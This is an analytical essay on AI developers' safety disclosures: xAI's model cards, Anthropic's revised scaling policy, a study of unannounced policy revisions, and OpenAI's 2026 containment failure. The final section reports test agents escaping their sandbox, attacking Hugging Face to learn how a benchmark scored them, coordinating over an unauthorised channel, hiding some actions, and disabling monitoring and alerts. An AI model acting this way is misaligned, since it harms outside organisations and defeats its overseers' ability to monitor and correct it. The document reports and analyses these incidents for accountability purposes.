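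But xAI was under several other pressures that summer. In the week before the criticism, an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised. New European duties for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect on 2 August, and the card mentions customers in the EU. xAI also wanted to sell Grok to other businesses, some of which expected documentation. Willison (2025), a software developer, argued that xAI had to do better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and gave the missing card as one of his reasons.

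xAI has not said why it published the card, and any of these pressures could have been enough. The law is a better explanation for what came later. When xAI (2025) revised its framework in December, it stated on the first page that the document complied with California's new transparency act. That act cannot account for the card of August, which came out before the governor signed it.

Marks and Barak both worked for companies that competed with xAI for customers and staff, and Anthropic advertises its caution. Their commercial interest is a reason to discount the word "reckless" and to ask why they chose to criticize xAI, but not a reason to doubt that xAI had published no card. Critics with a commercial motive do less harm when their audience can check their claims. Anyone could see that the card was missing, and xAI's own adviser did not dispute it.

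Barak's choice of target was somewhat selective. His own employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier. In February it had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days before publishing the safety report on it. Google and Meta, which Barak cited as examples of good practice, had both drawn criticism that spring for thin model cards. Still, publishing a late or brief report is different from publishing none for any model. Barak also praised four competitors, which gave up some of the advantage a purely commercial attack would have sought.

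Public criticism of this kind also helps hold the critic's own employer to the same standard. If Anthropic later released a leading model without a card, journalists could quote Marks's words back at the company. This may matter more than any effect on xAI, since Anthropic and OpenAI have more of a reputation for safety to lose.

There is little sign that xAI lost customers over the episode. Microsoft, which sells many companies' models through its Azure service, could have refused to sell Grok 4. Its own tests showed that Grok 4 was less aligned than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly, but it still put the model on sale, with a warning. The product page, Microsoft's *Grok 4*, says that the model carries a higher risk of harmful content and scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests. The warning resembles a restaurant hygiene card, except that nobody has measured how buyers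 respond to it.

### Safety reports since then

xAI's reports have become longer and, at least in one case, more punctual. When it published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April 2026, the model was already available to the public. The card is eight pages long. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) runs to about 40 pages and bears the date of the model's release, 12 August. Five days later xAI corrected several results, including those for self-harm and lying, and recorded the corrections in a changelog.

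Most of the extra pages describe what the model can do. xAI stated in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) that the card's primary purpose was to describe capabilities, and repeated this in the Grok 4.6 card. That card has 21 pages on coding, office work, engineering and similar skills before the safety material begins on page 28.

xAI's newer model cards, meanwhile, no longer list some safety topics. The shorter card for Grok 4.20 gave results from an audit of whether the model would sabotage its users or xAI, help with misuse, or show signs of knowing it was being tested. The tables of contents in the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards list no such audit.

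The cards also differ in how much detail they include about outside testers. For Grok 4.6, xAI named the firms that ran most of the coding and office tests, such as Mercor and Artificial Analysis, so a sceptical buyer could ask them about the scores. For Grok 4.20, it said that "third-party evaluators" had examined an early version for deception and scheming, but did not name them or give their findings. This fits the pattern in other industries, where companies lose more for harming customers than for harming strangers.

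Even so, a series of reports lets outsiders notice things that a company does not point out. AgentDojo measures how often hidden instructions, planted in material that an AI agent reads, can hijack the agent. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out malicious tasks such as fraud. The rates in xAI's cards for the two models are:

| Test | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
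| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 2% | 33% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks not refused | 14% | 30% |

A lower figure is better on both tests, so the newer model did worse. xAI printed the old and new figures side by side for lying, overconfidence and biological knowledge, but not for these two tests, so a reader would have to open both cards to see the decline. xAI may have changed how it ran the tests, which would make the comparison less reliable, but without the Grok 4 card nobody outside the company could have made the comparison.

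Google's record since 2025 is harder to judge from what it publishes. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists each card with the date the company published or last updated it. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, but the first card came out on 16 April, after users had gone three weeks without one. To judge whether a card was on time, a reader needs to see the date of its first version next to the model's release date.

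OpenAI excused GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, but it could not easily say the same of its main models of 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.4, from March, as a "frontier model". OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also named outside testers, which Google did in 2025 only after parliamentarians and journalists had pressed it. Any company that decides for itself which of its models count as frontier models can still use the exemption for lesser models.

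### Public grades

An open letter or an angry post puts pressure on a company for a few days. Regular public grades that compare every company on the same scale could keep up the pressure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, grades developers on how much they disclose about their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that also judges how well companies manage risk.

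The transparency index gives little support to the idea that grades keep companies improving. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the index's successive editions as showing that developers became more transparent at first and then less so. One possible reason is that the first grades led companies to publish whatever was easy to release, but a better score wasn't worth the drawbacks of releasing the rest. However, the average score can also fall because the questions became stricter or a different set of companies was graded.

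The summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index came out at about the same time as Grok 4. According to Nolan, it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with better transparency but found that every major company, including xAI, lacked a robust safety strategy. The companies were weakest on assessing risk and on planning how to keep control of their systems. This finding may help persuade lawmakers that the industry needs rules, but it puts less pressure on any one company, because customers have no supplier with a robust strategy to switch to.

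xAI did start to publish safety reports soon after that edition. As with the criticism from rival researchers, so much else was happening at the time that the grade's own contribution is impossible to isolate.

A model can also score well on disclosure and badly on safety. An index based only on whether a company publishes its AgentDojo result would give Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 the same mark, although attacks succeeded about 16 times as often against Grok 4.20. It would give a lower mark to a competitor that had a safer model but didn't publish the result. That is reasonable for a transparency index, since outsiders need the figures before they can judge anything else, but a buyer who read the mark as a measure of safety would choose the wrong model.

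A safety grade comes closer to what buyers and voters want to know. But unlike restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles, who could walk into the kitchen, the graders have to work largely from what companies choose to publish or tell them. A company can therefore still improve its grade by writing a better policy without changing how it tests its models.

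## Safety policies that change after publication

Outsiders often can't test a promise in a safety framework until the danger it covers arrives, and the company may rewrite the promise before then. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* calls the commitment that included this pledge the strongest any leading AI company had made. The article comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies.

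### The pledge and what replaced it

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not yet put in place the safeguards its models required.

Anthropic had already softened this pledge once. Zhu compared successive versions of the policy and found that in version 2.0, from October 2024, the company promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not provide the safeguards in time. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures instead. Yet Anthropic wrote in its published changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Until version 2.2,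 the company still made a narrower promise to pause training if a model in training became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard before Anthropic had met that standard.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. It still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one:

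- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

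Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation that worried Anthropic most. Both are also hard for outsiders to check, because they depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals. The company concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. The old pledge also depended on Anthropic's private judgement of whether a model had crossed a threshold, but Anthropic could make that judgement by studying its own models.

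Some of the new promises are easier to check. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, so anyone can notice if one is late. It also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for security and other safeguards, and grades its own progress. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments". Outside reviewers must examine a risk report only if it covers a model as powerful as described above and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version.

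### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had found the thresholds ambiguous, especially in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests but a long laboratory trial still left the size of the danger unclear. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a single company probably could not provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged the highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic added in the policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

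Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the earlier policy would have required a pause or slowdown. In his view, this could have badly damaged the company with little public benefit, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that a bad finding no longer has such consequences.

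In the honesty condition, the pledge raised g, the gain from overstating safety. Anyone could have seen whether Anthropic paused, but the pause depended on a finding that outsiders could not check. Removing the pledge gives Anthropic less to lose by admitting the finding, but also means that less will happen when it does.

Karnofsky thinks commitments can be useful. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic much better at resisting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, because people across the company knew this was a public goal. He thinks goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, and he considers protection against state-backed thieves unachievable in the time available without halting development, perhaps for years.

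### Whether an open retreat is honest

Karnofsky argues that it was better to change the policy early and explain why than to abandon it at the last moment. He believes no leading company would pause for long on its own under such a policy, and that regulators should not expect one to. He also points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an escape clause from version 2, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

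Mowshowitz agrees that breaking a promise openly and in advance is better than breaking it silently later, but he argues that Anthropic should still face consequences. The old clause would have let the company cross a dangerous threshold after a reckless competitor had done so, whereas the new policy allows it to cross first.

Critics mainly complained that people had relied on the pledge. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter said that people had based career decisions on it. Critics also quoted an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had scolded someone for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replied that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never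 change them. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression of a binding commitment, but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held accountable for breaking its promise. His view seems the better one. Anthropic was honest about its future conduct when it announced the change. But the announcement could not undo what the company had gained while people believed the pledge, such as the goodwill of researchers who might otherwise have opposed the company.

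A company that can revise its safety policy can withdraw a promise before it has to keep it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen", so the pledge was never tested. If a company can revise such a promise without consequence, the promise is close to cheap talk, and any reputational penalty has to come from the revision itself. Some people did penalize Anthropic for revising its policy, including Mowshowitz, who now treats its commitments as "only statements of intent". He quotes Ruben Bloom, who recalled employees reassuring him that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did.

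News of the retreat also reached well beyond specialists, with PC Gamer publishing *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the change to TIME by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher. Investors apparently did not mind much, since they later valued the company at $965 billion.

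Even this well-publicised change was hard to follow in Anthropic's own documents. Anthropic did not use the word "pause" in the announcement, and said instead that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to record the differences between versions in the changelog, but the entry for that version has two sentences, one calling the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and one linking to the announcement. A reader would have had to compare the two versions line by line to find every change.

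### Counting silent revisions

Zhu made this comparison across the industry in September 2026. The study began with every public version Zhu could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu selected twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the later version of a pair.

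A change counts as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who must act
- how strongly the company is bound ("will" is stronger than "may")
- what the company will disclose
- what follows from a test result

Rewording a sentence without changing its force does not count. Zhu then asked what someone could learn about each material change from the company's account alone:

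| Status | What a reader could learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Which commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta listed a change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| Partly announced | Which commitment or type of commitment changed, but not how | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it reviewed its framework, but not that the interval had grown from six months to twelve |
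| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that readers could not identify from the company's account. The strict version of the rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version does not:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

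lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Microsoft, for example, made 21 material changes in its 2026 revision. It announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce the other 13. Its strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 18/21, or 86%. Its lenient rate, which leaves them out, is 13/21, or 62%.

Zhu could calculate rates for eight of the twelve pairs:

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Words in the company's account |
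|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 4,710 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 14,274 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 1,971 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 863 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 358 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 1,353 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 291 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 2,139 |
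| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% | |

Longer explanations were not necessarily more informative. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was by far the longest, but Zhu still classed 58 of the version's 86 material changes as silent on the strict standard. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate of silent changes on that standard, with a 358-word list. Overall, lists had a somewhat lower silent rate than prose (61% against 70%), but with only eight pairs, the gap could easily be chance.

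The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. One revision removed a rare numerical promise, made in August 2025, not to deploy a model that lied on half or more of the questions in the MASK honesty test. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 about a week after making that promise, with a score of 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable. Outsiders can't check that statement against a published score, as they could with the limit.

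### More weakening than strengthening

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases, or 75%, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For instance, Google DeepMind's definition of one threshold for automated AI research had included the example of progress at twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement of that version described its definitions as "sharpened".

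The 75% leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls only to 70%. Companies therefore added many commitments while weakening most of the existing ones they changed.

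Companies also described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies were about equally likely to omit a weakening and a strengthening altogether, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. One possible innocent explanation is that the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have built than what they have dropped.

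The silent revision rates give every change equal weight. The end of Anthropic's pause pledge counts as announced, because the company explained at length that it was loosening its unilateral commitments. It didn't mention some other changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A company could have a high rate even though it announced its most important retreat, or a low rate even though it left a serious change unannounced.

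### Why a redline counts as zero

A redline is a copy of the new document that marks every insertion and deletion. Zhu gives any revision with a redline a rate of zero by definition, because a reader can see every change. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. Its list of current and prior versions includes one for version 2.2 and one for each of the small revisions after version 3.0, but none for version 3.0.

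Zhu tested the assumption on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five. A reader who relied only on the changelog and the version history would have missed two of them under the strict standard and one under the lenient standard.

Still, readers have to open a redline and work out which edits matter. In the revision to version 3.1, six of the fifteen marked passages were purely editorial. In May 2025 a freelance journalist wrote in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4. The journalist later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline linked from its version history, though the version history itself did not highlight the change. A redline of a complete rewrite such as version 3.0 would mark nearly the whole document and help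 readers little more than seeing the two versions side by side.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu, the study's only author, had a hypothesis about the result, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Claude, which helped with the first round of coding and ran the repeat checks, is an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

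The Claude models largely agreed with the final codes on whether a change was material, but much less on whether it was announced, partly announced or silent. On a sample of fifty commitments, agreement on the second question was below the level that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The strict rate varied less on that sample, at 52% and 55% for two models that had not done the original coding, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes. Across the whole study, however, Zhu's lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after a review of the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

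The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a document. Suppose a company weakens three commitments in one section and announces only one of them. Two of the three changes are silent if the coder counts each commitment separately, but none are if the coder counts the section as one unit and lets one announcement cover it. When Zhu counted by section in this way, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

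With only eight usable pairs, from six companies, one unusual revision can noticeably shift the results. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. The firmest conclusion is that readers who relied on these companies' own accounts would have missed many changes to what the companies had promised. Zhu published the old and new wording of each commitment with the coding, so readers can check any example.

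### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a legal requirement that companies list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. California already requires companies to justify material changes, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to provide a changelog. But a company can explain why it revised a policy, or describe the revision in general terms, without identifying each promise it changed.

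For version 3.0, Anthropic would have had to publish a list of about 86 entries. One entry would have recorded that the company had removed its promise to keep a list of capabilities needing investigation, and another that it had moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document. Employees, journalists or customers who had relied on a promise could have looked it up and asked the company to defend the change.

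The list would itself be a checkable claim. At present, a company that leaves a weakened promise out of its changelog has usually said nothing false. If it had to certify that the list was complete, an omission would make the certification false, and anyone with both versions of the policy could prove it. Readers would no longer have to work out what a company's silence means, which people often fail to do. The list would also help auditors, who will judge the company against the weakened promise if they see only the current policy.

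Companies could still sometimes evade the duty by arguing that a change was not material, or by hiding an important weakened commitment among dozens of minor entries. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty, but warns that companies could comply in form alone by marking every edit without showing which ones matter. A summary of the most important changes at the top would help, though someone outside the company might have to judge whether it was fair.

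The duty would not stop a company from weakening its promises, or make anyone punish it for doing so. It would work only if the old versions stayed public. Anthropic's separate compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changes it lists.

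## OpenAI's containment assurances and the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders can compare two versions of a safety policy if they have kept both. They have no similar way to check a company's claim that it isolates and monitors its models during tests, because the company owns the computers and the logs. They still learned of a failure in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which had its own security staff and records.

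### What OpenAI had said about isolation and monitoring

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) that it relied on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". Egress controls limit what can leave a network, including an agent's connections to the internet. OpenAI also wrote that it quickly identified and blocked emerging threats.

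The statement was vague about where the controls applied. It appeared under the heading "Mitigating malicious uses", and much of it concerned customers who might use a model for hacking. OpenAI did not mention its sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which it runs models during training and tests. But it did mention its infrastructure and the risk from insiders, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that the controls also covered the research network. OpenAI also conceded that no system could prevent all misuse without hindering legitimate security work.

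OpenAI was more specific on 21 July 2026, in the post that announced the agents' escape. "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment," OpenAI (2026) wrote, with network access only for installing software packages. Nobody could have relied on this statement before the attack, because it was published afterwards.

Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) qualified the company's claim about monitoring. OpenAI said it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was its largest training runs and its staff's own use of its best models. It had not monitored every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The word "monitoring" in December was therefore probably accurate for some of OpenAI's work, but readers could not tell which.

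Customers, who see only the finished product, could not have checked any of this beforehand, and outside testers could not have checked much more. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long hacking tasks, but those measurements don't show whether OpenAI's own network could contain the model. OpenAI's employees were able to check, and some of them had seen signs of trouble in May.

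### The warnings and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software without help. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

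The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an account of the company's longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
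| 4–8 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
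| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

The alert that led OpenAI to investigate came eight days after the attack began and 54 days after an agent first got online. OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. It says the people who handled the July outage did not understand what the team in May had seen. The company conceded in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

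Accounts differ on how OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had found the anomalous activity internally. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on OpenAI's 5 August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible. California's attorney general, who later sued OpenAI, writes that the company claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

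The first two accounts may both be right. OpenAI could have noticed odd behaviour on its own network and then found the link by talking to Hugging Face. The attorney general's version is harder to reconcile with an internal alert on 19 July, unless OpenAI could learn little from the alert alone. In any case, Hugging Face had detected the agents, stopped them and told the public before OpenAI knew whose they were.

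OpenAI might still have traced the attack without Hugging Face's announcement, because the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. It is unclear whether the company would then have told the public. It had not disclosed the signs from May and June when they occurred, though it may not have understood them then.

Hugging Face was much better placed to expose the failure than a customer would have been, because it had logs of the intrusion and, as the victim, a reason to investigate. The chance that outsiders would discover a failure of containment (q in the honesty condition) was close to zero until the agents damaged something that belonged to someone else. If they had broken into a small website with no security team, q might have stayed close to zero.

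### What OpenAI, METR and Redwood reported

OpenAI revised its description of the incident as it investigated. On 21 July it attributed the incident mainly to a "pre-release model". A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had shut the model down. It also reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few accounts in other evaluations.

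On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, which is 37 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's monitoring tool. This admission was more damaging than anything Hugging Face could have learned from its own logs.

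METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, released their own 91-page analysis the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not meant to have. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In July OpenAI wrote that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR's outside investigation corrected this account. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test would score them, since they had already worked out how to produce the answers. OpenAI's August post gives much the same explanation. Hugging Face's investigators supported OpenAI on another point. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report,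 had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR was open about the terms of its work:

- Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The plan had been two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to supply records that had been missing.
- OpenAI paid no fee. It did provide free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, which the researchers needed in order to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.
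- OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that, apart from the cases it marks, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.
- OpenAI chose the period and the questions. Its own investigation and its plans for repair were out of scope, and so was the agents' earlier behaviour in training.

These terms left out much of what readers of OpenAI's assurances would most want to know. The review period excluded the warnings of late May. It included 27 June, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI for information about who saw the warnings and why nobody stopped the tests. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

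METR also had a milder form of the problem that the pollution auditors in Gujarat had. It did not depend on OpenAI for a fee, but it did depend on companies for access. METR acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this worry had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Evaluators with a standing right of access, discussed in a later section, might feel this pressure less.

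Even with full access to the logs, an auditor couldn't have assumed they were accurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had disguised some of what they did, though all the cases METR saw were small.

### How other companies' incidents came to light

Other companies' models had also attacked outsiders. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models had placed harmful software in a public code library, and 15 systems ran it. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September. In August, Meta announced that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

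Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents themselves, whereas Hugging Face had announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. But Anthropic's disclosure looks less spontaneous because its incidents went back to April, and it announced them only after the attack on Hugging Face had given every developer a reason to search its logs. Either Anthropic had not noticed the incidents for up to three months, or it had noticed and not told the public, and neither explanation would reassure readers about its monitoring.

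Some OpenAI incidents also became public late. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July posts mention no government website. On 28 July the company wrote that it had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack. This may have been an honest summary of an unfinished review, but Australians with data on those websites could not have learned from it that they had reason to worry.

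Companies may do better if they disclose first. California sued only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta had admitted to break-ins of their own, and Anthropic's share offering went ahead three days after the suit. If investors and prosecutors do reward early disclosure, companies have a good reason to look for their own failures.

Three companies are too few to support that conclusion, and their cases differed in other ways. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face and gained control of part of its platform, which would have attracted prosecutors however the news came out. State officials were already pursuing OpenAI for other reasons before the attack. In June, 42 states had sent it a joint subpoena about advertising, health data and ChatGPT's effect on minors (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Anthropic and Meta made their announcements when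 the public already knew that such things could happen, so theirs were probably less shocking.

There is also evidence that the law, as well as public opinion, can penalise companies for candour. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out that the state based its allegations partly on what OpenAI had published about itself. A company that had searched its logs less carefully would have given prosecutors less evidence.

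### Pauses and new promises

The attack disrupted OpenAI's work. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running its most capable models in its research systems wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

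On 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI again paused training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public in November.

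These setbacks were real, but most were not reputational penalties in the sense used here. OpenAI accepted them to repair its systems and avoid another attack, and none of them depended on customers or investors trusting the company less. In August OpenAI said it was also slowing down because of early evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra's test results might have led to a delay even without the attack on Hugging Face.

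Fear for its reputation may still have influenced OpenAI. A company that expected nobody to care would have had less reason to announce the pauses or to devote so much computing power to monitoring. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity being monitored.

The new promises are more specific than the old ones. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every test and every reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. On 16 September OpenAI also published rules for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain" (quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts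 for OpenAI*).

Someone with the logs could count how many alerts arrived on time, whereas nobody could have checked the December statement that way. But customers still don't have the logs, so they depend on OpenAI to report its own failures. It has reported some. In early October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

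### Customers, investors and prosecutors

If customers had left OpenAI in large numbers, its revenue should have suffered. The available figures suggest it didn't, though they are not solid. In August, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) that the company's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. In late September, Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), but relied on unnamed sources. An increase of three-quarters in about seven weeks would be extraordinary even for OpenAI, so the two figures may measure different things, or one may be wrong.

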